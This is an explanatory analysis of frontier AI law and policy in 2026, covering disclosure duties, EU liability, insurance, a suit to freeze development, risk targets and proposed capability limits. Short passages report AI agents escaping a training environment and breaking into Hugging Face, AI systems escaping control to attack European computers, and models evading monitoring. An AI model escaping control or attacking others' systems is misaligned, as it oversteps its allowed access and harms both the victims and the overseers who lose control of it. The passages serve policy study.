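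Anthropic made a more specific disclosure in an amended filing of 10 November, telling investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. The threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. The company based its disclosure on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR had published its own assessment of the speed-up five days before the filing.

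Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework", so crossing one of its thresholds breaks no law, but hiding the crossing from investors might. The federal appeals court for California has held, in cases against Alphabet and Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by presenting something as a possibility when it has already happened. Investors could have made that argument against Anthropic if it had kept describing the threshold as one it might cross. The company may have disclosed the crossing for this reason, but that is a guess.

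A frank warning in a prospectus mostly protects the company, because shareholders can hardly claim to have been deceived about a risk it described at length. Disclosure doesn't make the company any safer, and new shareholders will have little say over safety. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's founders will largely control the company through a special class of share, so an outside investor who wants more caution, or less, can sell but can't expect to outvote them. Together with employees, the founders can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance.

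### Product liability in the EU

Lawsuits by injured people can cost a developer, and therefore its investors, much more than a fine. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some of these suits easier. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't use the directive itself against a private company.

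The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

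Both the company that built a system and the developer of a defective model inside it can be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or authorised representative. A contract that caps the developer's liability to its customer doesn't limit the victim's claim.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own, so the women the Dublin bank refused couldn't claim under it. Neither could a company like Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim.

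It is uncertain how the directive would apply to a catastrophe. Suppose a terrorist gets round a model's weak safeguards and uses its advice to make a nerve agent. The victims could argue that the safeguards were defective, and the terrorist's role would not by itself reduce the developer's liability. The directive also stops countries from capping total liability, which they could previously do at €70 million or more. But a developer generally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Methods for testing frontier models are immature enough that this defence might sometimes succeed.

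In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and to link a company's breach of duty to the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for discrimination by an AI system therefore still depend on 27 sets of national rules, along with the EU's existing equality and data protection laws.

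### Why insurers are excluding AI

None of the frontier laws requires a developer or deployer to carry insurance. Insurers could still encourage caution by charging careless companies more, as they do for buildings without sprinklers, but some are moving to exclude AI risks instead. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for certain policies, which could apply to almost any claim arising from a company's use of AI.

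Many companies depend on the same few models, so one fault could cause losses at many of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €1 million because of AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing €100 million, and will very rarely see more than 130. If all 10,000 companies use one model and the losses come from a single fault that hits them together, the average yearly cost is still €100 million. But the insurer would pay nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and €10 billion in the other, which could bankrupt it.

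Insurers also lack the long record of claims that lets them price fire and car insurance. Audit reports and incident data could help fill that gap, but the three states keep incident reports confidential, and the first Illinois audits are at least a year away. Specialist insurers have started to sell policies for AI failures, though no private insurer could cover the worst outcomes that the frontier laws address.

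Deployers are the most exposed. A customer they harm can still sue them, while the developer's contract may limit what they can recover from the developer and the AI exclusion may remove their insurance cover. A company that renewed its general liability policy in 2026 should check whether the policy now contains the exclusion.

### The suit to stop frontier development

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court on 12 November 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. No regulator has attempted this. The plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI.

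The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

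Private plaintiffs can win a court order under the law without proving that a catastrophe has already happened, but they must show that the practices cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court made that easier for nonprofits in 2023, when it held that an organisation can count resources it diverted to counter a threat to its mission, as long as it didn't spend them just to prepare a lawsuit.

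Winning a freeze will be much harder. The companies can argue that California's legislature considered these dangers when it passed SB 53 and chose to require disclosure instead of banning development. Judges are also reluctant to use a general business law to settle a question of national policy. The plaintiffs seem more likely to win a narrower order, such as one against a single practice that they can tie to a violation of a specific law.

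The plaintiffs' best evidence is in their complaint, which quotes the companies' own executives warning that the technology could cause catastrophic harm. Such warnings help protect a developer from shareholder claims, but in this case the plaintiffs can use them to argue that the developer knew of the danger and carried on.

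## Whether the duties match the size of the risks

Most legal duties on frontier developers reveal risks but do little to lower them directly. That may be enough if the risks are small, but not if they are as large as some developers warn. Nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to say whether the duties are sufficient. The events of 2026 are a better guide than any estimate because they show which dangers the duties covered and which they missed.

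### What a match would look like

A duty matches a risk if it reduces the risk to a level society accepts in comparable activities, at a reasonable cost. To judge that, a lawmaker needs to know how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether the duty would change either.

Governments treat one disaster as worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years. Under 2001 guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the risk from an industrial site is intolerable if the site has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people or more. Suppose an AI model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That averages ten deaths a year, fewer than lightning kills in the United States in a typical year, but the attack is five times as likely as an accident at the British limit and would kill 200 times as many people.

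California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at a similar number of casualties, but it doesn't specify how unlikely developers must make such an event.

Some duties lower risk directly. For example, signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to encrypt their models' weights, which makes the weights harder to steal. But a duty to publish a safety framework lowers risk only if somebody reacts, such as when a regulator asks questions or an executive delays a release to avoid publishing an embarrassing result.

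### How nuclear power and aviation do it

An American company must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a nuclear reactor is safe enough to get the licence it needs to run it. Under the commission's 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the goal came to 1 in 2 million a year. The commission also aims for serious damage to a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. If all of the roughly 94 American reactors just met that target, the country would have one such accident about every 106 years. These figures guide the commission's decisions but aren't strict conditions of a licence.

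Aircraft makers need a certificate for each new design. Under American and European guidance, any single failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, so the limit for all of them together is about once in ten million flight hours.

| | Numerical target | Who has to show what | Can the company start without approval? |
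|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Core damage at most once in 10,000 reactor-years | The operator shows that the plant is safe enough | No |
| Large aircraft | Each catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours | The manufacturer shows that the design meets the standard | No |
| Frontier AI under the EU Code | None | The developer argues that the risks are acceptable | Yes |
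| Frontier AI under the state laws | None | The developer describes its approach; the Attorney General has to prove a breach | Yes |

Approval doesn't guarantee safety. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had left much of the checking to Boeing employees, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a fault in the flight controls faster than the crews did. An AI regulator that relied on the developer's tests and assumptions could also approve an unsafe system.

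### Why nobody has such figures for AI

A clean record can't prove that a disaster is rare enough. As a rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in n years of operation, one can be 95% confident only that its yearly probability is below 3/n. To show that a model met the British limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, its developer would need 15,000 years without a disaster, or 300 years with fifty similar models running at once.

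Aircraft makers have the same problem, since no one tests an aeroplane for three billion hours before certifying it. Instead, they test parts separately and multiply the failure rates. If a crash requires two independent parts to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the combined rate is once in ten billion hours.

Multiplying failure rates is much less reliable for AI safeguards. Suppose a model's training fails to stop one attack in 1,000, and a separate filter also misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, one attack in a million gets through. But a request disguised as harmless schoolwork may get past both. If a tenth of the attacks that get past the training also get past the filter, one in 10,000 gets through, a hundred times as many. Attackers can also try thousands of prompts and share the ones that work, whereas cracks in an engine appear more or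 less at random.

Developers therefore mostly set limits on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the central steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The test measures the difference in their success rates, but the yearly risk also depends on how many people attempt an attack, which a developer has no good way of finding out. Suppose the difference means that the model makes each serious attempt 0.1 percentage points more likely to succeed. The model then adds a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 if there is one attempt a year, and nearly 1 in 10 if there are a hundred.

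Measurements of a model's capabilities may also go out of date. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has called the science of capability evaluation underdeveloped, partly because researchers can't predict how much later training or better tools will improve a model. Developers also replace models within months, while engineers have studied some nuclear reactor designs for half a century.

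The lack of numbers is a weak reason to set no limits, though. American regulators had licensed commercial reactors for more than 25 years before they adopted numerical goals. They relied on thick walls, backup systems and wide safety margins, and improved their calculations later.

### Disclosure first, because evidence is thin

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* gives the fullest defence of the approach that Governor Newsom's experts recommended and SB 53 adopted. It describes an evidence dilemma in which a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by requiring companies to produce the evidence for the next law.

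Recent history supports the first half of the dilemma. A lawmaker who wanted to limit dangerous models in 2023 would naturally have limited the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But most of OpenAI's progress over the next two years came from a later stage, in which models practise solving problems. A licence based on the first stage would have created a lot of paperwork and missed the main development. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect AI to be harder to regulate well than most new technologies. They cite solar power, whose growth forecasters underestimated for more than a decade.

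Supporters of stricter rules reply that the companies produce most of this evidence about themselves. If a developer tests for the wrong thing, its disclosure will be useless even if it is honest. They can also point out that some evidence appears only when the harm occurs. Carnegie's analysis partly agrees. It argues that SB 53 shouldn't be the last word, and that California will need better information on serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Supporters of disclosure still haven't said how many incidents, or which test results, would be enough to move from disclosure to limits, so a company that prefers disclosure can always ask for another year of evidence.

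### Verified limits before release

Civil society groups, politicians and researchers wrote to the European Council in November. According to Uuk, they argue that systemic risk changed dramatically in 2026, because models such as Mythos acquired dangerous hacking skills and AI systems that had escaped control attacked European computers. They want full enforcement, checks on what developers declare, and EU support for an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed, but they don't ask for a licence before every release.

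Others would go further. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain both development and release in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives options for doing this. One is to cap models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and have outside evaluators test companies' internal models. Another is to make companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Companies then couldn't use a model finished in March 2027 to help build its successor until December.

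A rule based on dates is attractive because an inspector can check it without deciding whether a model is safe. The best argument for such limits is that some failures can't be undone. After a bad release, a regulator can fine the company but can't recall a pathogen or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Sceptics answer that the hard questions are still open. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a company breaks a ban on self-improving AI when it uses a coding agent to clean up its training software, or only when the agent also runs experiments and picks the best results. He finds it more practical to require an evaluation before a model works on its successor, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether the model had passed. Lorica says he is cautious about new regulation, but a company's lawyers would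 ask the same questions.

The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* proposes that elected leaders decide how much risk to tolerate, while industry bodies under government oversight do the technical work, as in finance and electric power. This would help with the government's shortage of expertise. But it would also give developers influence over their examiners, so the government would need enough specialists to notice when an industry body was too lenient.

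### What heavier duties cost

Dean Ball's *What Should Be Done* (FAI, 2026), written for a Washington think tank before he joined OpenAI, makes the best 2026 case against requiring approval before release. He had predicted that the voluntary testing scheme in the June executive order would turn into compulsory licensing, and he saw the export directive on Fable and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 as proof. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he argues that a developer earns most of its margin in the few months before rivals catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period. He adds that the data centres now under construction are meant to serve customers all over the world, not a hundred companies on a government list.

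AEI, another Washington think tank, adds that large developers can absorb the cost of a licence more easily than start-ups can, so licensing would leave fewer competitors and push them to make similar products. Delay also causes less visible harm, such as when a hospital gets a security model a month late and is open to attack for that month. Critics of nuclear regulation similarly argue that expensive licensing kept coal plants running, and that coal smoke killed far more people than reactors did.

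Whether a government review is worth its cost depends on how likely it is to prevent a disaster, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model earns an extra $6 billion in profit over six months, and a review takes up 30 days of that period. The review then costs about $1 billion. American transport officials value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, so the review would have to prevent about 77 deaths on average to be worth it. It would do so if it lowered the chance of a pandemic that kills 100,000 people by 1 in 1,300. The review is therefore worthwhile if reviewers would catch such a danger in one of every 100 models, but not if they would catch it in only one of every 10,000. This calculation doesn't count customers' losses from the delay or subtract the part of the developer's loss that rivals gain.

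Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply to Ball's examples that a statute with a published standard, a deadline and a route of appeal could burden developers less than the improvised powers behind the export directive. AEI's essay also accepts that models like Mythos pose very clear risks, so the disagreement is over how to address them.

Cost is a weak objection to disclosure rules, because a large developer spends far more on a single training run than on writing a framework and a few reports. Politics may limit heavier duties. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects President Trump to veto strict rules and concludes that light ones are the realistic option.

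### Mythos and the duties on hacking

In June 2026, two months after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the time left to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks was months, not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies gave a similar warning in a letter about hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

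SB 53 already applied to the April release. Anthropic had to follow its own framework. It also had to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment if giving the model to partners for their own use counts as deployment, which it probably does. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk did not cover the more immediate danger, a criminal using the model as a tool.

The EU's rules cover that danger. A signatory that puts such a model on the European market has to assess how much it could help human hackers and keep that risk within limits the signatory sets itself. However, the European Commission couldn't demand access or impose a fine until August.

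Giving defenders the model first did the most to lower the risk, but Anthropic chose to do this and neither system specifically required it. OpenAI did something similar with Astra in September, after the model reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own policy. It planned a broad release, but Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities at first. A competitor that had signed the Code might have broken it by releasing everything at once, but California has no rule against dangerous releases.

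### AI that speeds up AI research

The duties fit this risk least well. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by the company's own models, but the increase is hard to doubt.

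It is much less clear how dangerous this automation is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks can't show whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities do, or whether people can still oversee the work. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, likewise finds good evidence of rapid automation but weaker evidence about how much acceleration and danger will follow. It supports some preparation now, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

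California's law doesn't treat faster AI research as a catastrophic risk in itself. A developer whose research doubled in speed could leave that out of its regular summaries to the state, as long as no model seemed likely to escape control or cause one of the other listed harms. Under the EU Code, the model report would cover a model's role in building other models, but it isn't due until the model goes on the market.

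Anthropic published its measurements voluntarily. It also told investors that it had met its own threshold for faster AI development, probably more because of securities law than because of any of the frontier AI laws.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update can't simply patch them. They don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies will move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

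They told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to publish. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two attacks its researchers found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

As far as the public facts go, no frontier AI law clearly required the companies to report the December findings to anyone:

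- Nobody was hurt and no model is known to have deceived its developer, so the findings weren't a critical safety incident in California.
- California's summaries of risks from internal use cover attacks that a model carries out without human oversight. A discovery that people could later use in an attack probably falls outside them.
- The models were unreleased, so no model report was due in the EU. No attack or theft had taken place, so the Code's deadlines for incidents didn't apply either.

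The companies may have been able to report the discovery through their testing agreements with CAISI, but those agreements are voluntary. Another developer could have kept the same discovery secret or sold it.

This case poses a problem for all three camps. Public disclosure of the methods would have helped attackers, so a confidential duty to report would suit it better. A licence before release would have come too late, because the danger appeared during testing. Requiring a developer to tell one government office about a discovery like this would impose almost no burden. The companies fairly argue against slowing such research because adversaries could find the same flaws. That is a reason to tell defenders early, and it doesn't weaken the case for a duty to report.

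### Do the rules change what developers do?

In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that it was too early to tell whether the duties match the size of the risks, and it still is. Most later research has scored what companies write in their frameworks, which is easier to observe than whether they test more carefully or hold back a dangerous model.

A good study would be hard to design even with full access. The major developers came under the EU's and California's rules at about the same time, so there is no similar group without rules to compare them with, and many already had frameworks by then. Serious incidents are also too rare for a simple count to show whether a law works. If the industry normally had four a year and a new law had no effect, there would still be two or fewer in about one year in four.

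Individual cases offer some evidence but can't settle the question. If the Midas Project's complaint is right, SB 53 changed OpenAI's paperwork more than its testing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. That was a larger change than any publicly known to have come from the new laws, and it followed an incident rather than an order. But the EU has been able to impose fines only since August, and outsiders wouldn't know if the threat of fines had led a company to quietly abandon a risky release.

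### The developers' own proposal for limits

OpenAI has proposed something closer to a limit than anything in American law. In November, Pachocki (2026) suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

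Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training:

perplexity = e^L

L is the average, over many tokens, of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, L is about 2.08 and the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

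Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's own figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he sees three drawbacks to using this score as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes these drawbacks and includes his figures.

The score leaves out everything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on the score could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also deliberately worsen the score without making the model less capable. A limit on the first stage would push companies towards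 more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. He would also track a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Pachocki had acknowledged the first problem himself. Ivanov tried to measure it in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models with published weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't take for granted, a limit would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. It could do even less for a while, since OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

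*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easily a company could evade such a limit. A model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a pause, and AI capabilities could then rise quickly if the limit ended or somebody stole the methods. They still support a limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and companies could improve the standard later.

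That condition is the main thing missing. Constantin notes that OpenAI didn't propose where to set the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. As with the Joint Commitment, a large developer could make the promise enforceable in California by writing a specific limit into its safety framework as a safeguard against loss of control. The promise would then be enforceable at least until the developer rewrote the framework.

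## How differing rules change what companies and governments do

A developer that sells in places with different rules can follow the strictest rules everywhere, build separate versions, withhold a product from the strictest market, move some of its work, or lobby for weaker or uniform rules. In 2025 and 2026, the leading developers mostly sold the same models everywhere and lobbied for one set of rules. American states copied one another's laws. Governments that want international rules have so far produced declarations that the United States and China have not joined.

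### When a strict rule spreads

Suppose a developer sells worldwide and one region adopts a strict rule. Following the rule everywhere would cost $100 million a year, and building a separate version for the region would cost $150 million, so the developer follows the rule everywhere. If following it everywhere cost $300 million instead, the developer would build the separate version. It would leave the region only if the cheaper option cost more than the developer earns there.

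| Cost of following the rule everywhere | Cost of a separate version | Yearly earnings in the region, before these costs | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $150 million | $500 million | Follow the rule everywhere |
| $300 million | $150 million | $500 million | Split |
| $300 million | $150 million | $120 million | Leave |
| $100 million | $150 million | $80 million | Leave |

Paperwork requirements should spread across borders more easily than rules that delay releases. A safety framework costs about the same to write whether it covers one region or the whole world, so a developer has little reason to write two. But suppose a rule delays each release by a month, and the delay costs $50 million in the strict region and $250 million elsewhere. A developer that follows the rule everywhere loses $300 million, while one that delays only the regional launch loses $50 million.

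Moving development to another jurisdiction usually does little to avoid the rules, because the EU's and New York's apply to models that people there can use, wherever the developer trained them. A company can gain more by keeping a model in-house for longer. If it uses its best model internally for six months before selling it in Europe, its EU model report is due six months later than if it had sold the model there immediately.

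### What companies did in Europe

The best-known delays in releasing AI products in Europe had little to do with rules on severe risk. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones, and had blamed the delay on the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, barred companies based in the EU from using its multimodal models directly, although Europeans could use products that others had built on them. Meta had earlier complained that European regulation was unpredictable, after a dispute over training on users' personal data.

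All three cases began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU and the United States on the same day, 7 August 2025, five days after those duties started. That fits the prediction about paperwork, but it is a weak test because the European Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether developers will start holding models back.

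Sometimes a company can't limit a restriction to the users it covers. When the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

The choices on the Code of Practice also fit the model fairly well. Most leading developers signed, and signing probably required little change because their own frameworks already contained much of what the Code requires. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers that found a great deal of alignment between the two. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules, which could affect how it trains every model, overreach. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, so its refusal was closer to lobbying than to withdrawing from the EU market.

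OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the clearest sign that a European rule is spreading. Although OpenAI wrote it for California, it covers harmful manipulation, a risk on the EU's list but not on California's. The company evidently found it easier to write one document for both places.

### OpenAI's change of position on SB 53

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). In August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, the company's chief global affairs officer warned Governor Newsom in a letter that the wrong rules could push start-ups out of California and that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws that burdened their American rivals (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International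 and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI also lobbied against the bill. Kim (2026) reports in *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, gave a large sum to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns for a single federal rule.

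On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring during training and evaluation and better cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin reports that no other major AI developer had yet asked for changes to the law. In September, OpenAI backed further Californian bills and called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules, according to Forkast.

The Hugging Face break-in explains the content of the August request, because OpenAI's agents had escaped during training and testing, but it can't explain the whole change. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* reports that OpenAI had already endorsed the Illinois bill, which includes yearly audits. Lehane (2026) praised all three state laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* on 15 July, five days before the company connected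 its models to the attack. He calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can then adopt. OpenAI had put the idea into a blueprint for federal law in June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

OpenAI's aim therefore changed less than its position on SB 53, because it wanted a single rule in both years. In 2025 it hoped to get one by stopping state regulation. By 2026 Congress was still deadlocked, and matching state laws were probably the quickest way to get something close to a single rule. The company had also become willing to accept more in that rule, including audits it would have to pay for.

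The request may also have a commercial motive. An expert interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks it could help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI reported that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If it has already spent $200 million on monitoring, a law requiring such monitoring would add almost nothing to its costs, while a rival with no monitoring would have to spend the $200 million. The suspicion is reasonable, but a good safety rule would also hinder careless rivals. If California kept SB 53's $500 million revenue test for the new duties, they would also apply to large competitors but not to start-ups.

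### Why governments copy one another

A government that regulates alone may fear losing companies or falling behind a rival country while gaining little safety. In a 2025 letter, Lehane played on both fears by comparing AI rules to regulations that might have slowed Californian aerospace companies during the Space Race. Britain decided against a separate AI law because of a similar worry about losing access to the best models.

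Fears that AI rules will drive developers out of a state go beyond the evidence. A developer that moved its offices from California to Texas would probably still have to follow SB 53 while it served Californians, so it would gain little by moving. But California would lose jobs and tax revenue, so its legislators may not want to risk finding out whether a developer that threatens to leave would do so.

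Copying another state's law reduces that risk. The text has already survived industry opposition, companies know how to comply with it, and critics can't easily call the state an outlier. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect", in which New York's RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill quickly became more like SB 53 after it became law. A bipartisan draft federal law in June 2026 later included the same core duties.

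States also copied one another's omissions. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in the state, but lawmakers removed that ban. No later bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived the full shutdown requirement that had made SB 1047 so controversial. Illinois is an exception to the pattern of copying because it added an audit to a law that was otherwise mostly copied.

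### Did the EU export its rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. Companies may apply the rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already comply.

CSIS argues that the frontier rules look alike because many of the same people and companies helped to write them at about the same time, between 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 in California and then chaired the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and co-wrote the expert report that shaped SB 53. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gave their views in both California and the EU, as did many of the same civil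 society groups, some of which shared funders. Few participants came from poorer countries.

CSIS also points out that the EU was still negotiating its rules for general-purpose models when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and that the order's compute threshold became a benchmark for both European negotiators and U.S. states.

The timing somewhat supports the rival explanation. The EU passed its Act more than a year before California passed SB 53, and Lehane wrote in his letter that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. CSIS's conclusion also serves its aim of persuading an administration hostile to European regulation that the state laws are homegrown.

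The details of the laws, though, favour CSIS's view that common authorship explains the similarities. None of the three states adopted the 10^25 threshold, the power to designate smaller models, or the risk of mass manipulation, and one would expect some of these distinctively European features if the states had copied Europe. The states took the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order, as South Korea seems to have done. The Brussels effect may still explain part of what companies do, as OpenAI's inclusion of manipulation in a Californian document suggests.

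### What fragmentation costs and what it teaches

Suppose a developer is subject to ten separate sets of rules, and complying with each costs $5 million a year. The $50 million total is 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. Lehane argued in 2026 that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources from safety, especially at start-ups. That objection is fair to fragmentation in general but weaker against the current state laws, which nearly match and put most of their duties on large developers.

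Differing rules may be most burdensome just after an incident. A developer whose agents have broken into another company has to check the event against several definitions, then report to different offices on different deadlines, while its engineers are still trying to stop the agents. Each authority also receives only some of the information, because each requires different documents.

Differences between laws can also reveal mistakes. States that copy one another's laws save effort, but they also copy any gaps. California placed the Hugging Face break-in outside the definition it shares with New York and Illinois, while South Korea's draft incident rules, which were written separately, might well have covered it.

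The effects of Illinois's audits will be hard to measure, even though CSIS calls the states laboratories of democracy and the audits do look like an experiment. The same few developers sell in every state, so once Illinois requires audits, there will be no comparable group of large American developers without them. Researchers will have to compare the companies before and after 2028, and much else will also have changed.

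### Why rivals struggle to slow down together

Even developers that agree on the danger may find it hard to pause at the same time. Suppose two are deciding whether to pause work on their next models. The figures show how much each outcome is worth to one developer, in billions of dollars, including the value it places on avoiding a disaster. The other developer's position is the same.

| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
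|---|---|---|
| The developer pauses | 10 | 3 |
| The developer continues | 12 | 6 |

Each company gets more by continuing, whether its rival pauses ($12 billion rather than $10 billion) or continues ($6 billion rather than $3 billion). Both therefore continue and get $6 billion each, although each would get $10 billion if both paused. A penalty of more than $3 billion for continuing would make pausing the better choice. If an inspector would catch a secret violation only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $6 billion. A voluntary promise carries no such penalty, and a private contract between competitors might break the law.

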